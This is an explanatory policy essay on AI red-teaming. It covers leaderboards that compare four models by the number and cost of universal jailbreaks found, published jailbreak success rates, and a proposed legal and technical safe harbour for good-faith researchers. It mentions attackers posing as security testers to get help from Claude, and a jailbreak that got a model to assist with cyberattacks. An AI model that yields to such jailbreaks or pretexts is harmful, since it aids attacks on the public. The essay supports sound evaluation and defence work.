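Private groups can compare different providers' safeguards. In July 2026 FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, ran the same attacks against four leading models. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, it says it did this because companies usually compare a new model's safeguards with those of their previous model, so readers can't tell which company protects the public best.

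FAR.AI tried 1,000 random combinations of publicly known jailbreak methods and 500 combinations chosen with expert guidance. It counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or cybersecurity. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) gives the results:

| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Cost of finding one |
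|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | Over $14,200 |

This is good evidence that some providers safeguard their models much better than others. All four faced the same published methods, so unusually clever attackers can't explain the failures of Grok and Gemini. Skill still made a large difference. The random combinations produced 63 universal jailbreaks of Grok, while the expert-guided ones produced 385 from half as many attempts.

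The two zeros are weaker evidence of safety. If one attack in 500 worked, 1,500 independent attempts would still all fail about 5 per cent of the time (0.998¹⁵⁰⁰). More importantly, the attacks came from a fixed list, and a determined attacker will also try others. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that a universal jailbreak got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. One of its writers had carried out research that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models.

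Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* makes similar comparisons and updates them as new models come out. It has tested the chemical and biological safeguards of 54 models and keeps its test questions private so that companies can't train their models on them. It estimates that a single jailbreak attempt seeking help with chemical weapons succeeds 1.4 per cent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 per cent against Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, someone who made ten would succeed at least once about 13 per cent of the time against Astra and 44 per cent against Neon.

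Neither group can order a company to improve, but customers and journalists can read the scores. A company that scores badly can't easily claim the standard is impossible to meet if its competitors scored well.

### A safe harbour for researchers

Researchers may break a provider's usage policy by testing its safeguards. OpenAI's terms, for example, have long forbidden users to bypass its protective measures. Testing whether a filter stops dangerous requests requires sending it some, which looks like misuse to the provider. A university researcher could lose her account halfway through a study. She might also fear a lawsuit, since US computer crime and copyright laws broadly ban getting around technical protections.

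An unpaid researcher who lacks Amazon's lawyers and its chief executive's access to cabinet members may decide that it is safer not to look for flaws. The provider then misses some that it would have wanted to know about, and the public hears mainly from testers the company has invited.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre, Kevin Klyman and colleagues proposed that companies make two promises to people who test their models in good faith and follow rules for reporting what they find. The first is a legal promise not to sue these researchers, and the second is a technical promise not to close their accounts. The second promise matters because a ban can end a research project even if nobody goes to court.

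The proposal is meant to keep companies from picking only friendly researchers. A company could let an independent organisation, such as a university, decide who qualifies, or it could offer suspended researchers a fair appeal, with reasons for the decision. Hundreds of researchers signed a letter in support.

Companies have adopted parts of the idea. Around the time of the proposal, OpenAI extended its existing protection for security researchers to some research on model safety. In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs programmes for reporting security flaws, published a standard promise for its customers to use, under which they agree to treat good-faith AI testing as authorised and not to take legal action. After Fable's suspension, Anthropic opened a HackerOne programme for reporting possible cybersecurity jailbreaks of the model and said it would create a team to monitor these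 reports around the clock. AI Frontiers nevertheless considers the system for reporting jailbreaks broken. Inviting people to report flaws is also a narrower commitment than promising never to punish them for looking.

The main objection is that a safe harbour would protect attackers, who can also call themselves researchers. This is a real danger, since the GTG-1002 spies told Claude they were testing clients' defences for legitimate security companies. If a provider had to leave every self-described researcher's account open, its bans would lose much of their value.

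A claim to be a researcher is more credible when someone makes it before testing a model. If they make it only after the provider catches them, it is almost no evidence, because an honest researcher and a criminal would both say the same thing. Lying is much riskier for an attacker who has to register beforehand, give their name, describe what they will test and report the results within a fixed time. The university or other body that approves applicants can also check whether they have done such work before. The provider can do all this without turning off its classifiers, and criminal law still applies to anyone who uses the model's answers to attack someone.

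The rules could be stricter for biology than for ordinary fraud. If an honest researcher gets a model to explain how to make a dangerous virus, someone could steal the instructions from her. For such subjects, it makes sense to require secure storage, a private report to the provider and, where possible, harmless substitute questions. Identity checks would make registration more reliable but would exclude some researchers who have good reason to stay anonymous.

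A promise not to sue researchers who follow the rules seems clearly worth making, because they pose little additional danger and often find problems the company missed. A promise never to close their accounts is riskier. A provider might instead suspend a registered account when it sees signs of a real attack, then let an independent reviewer decide within a few days whether to restore it. An honest researcher would lose some time, but the provider could not permanently exclude her merely because she had embarrassed it.
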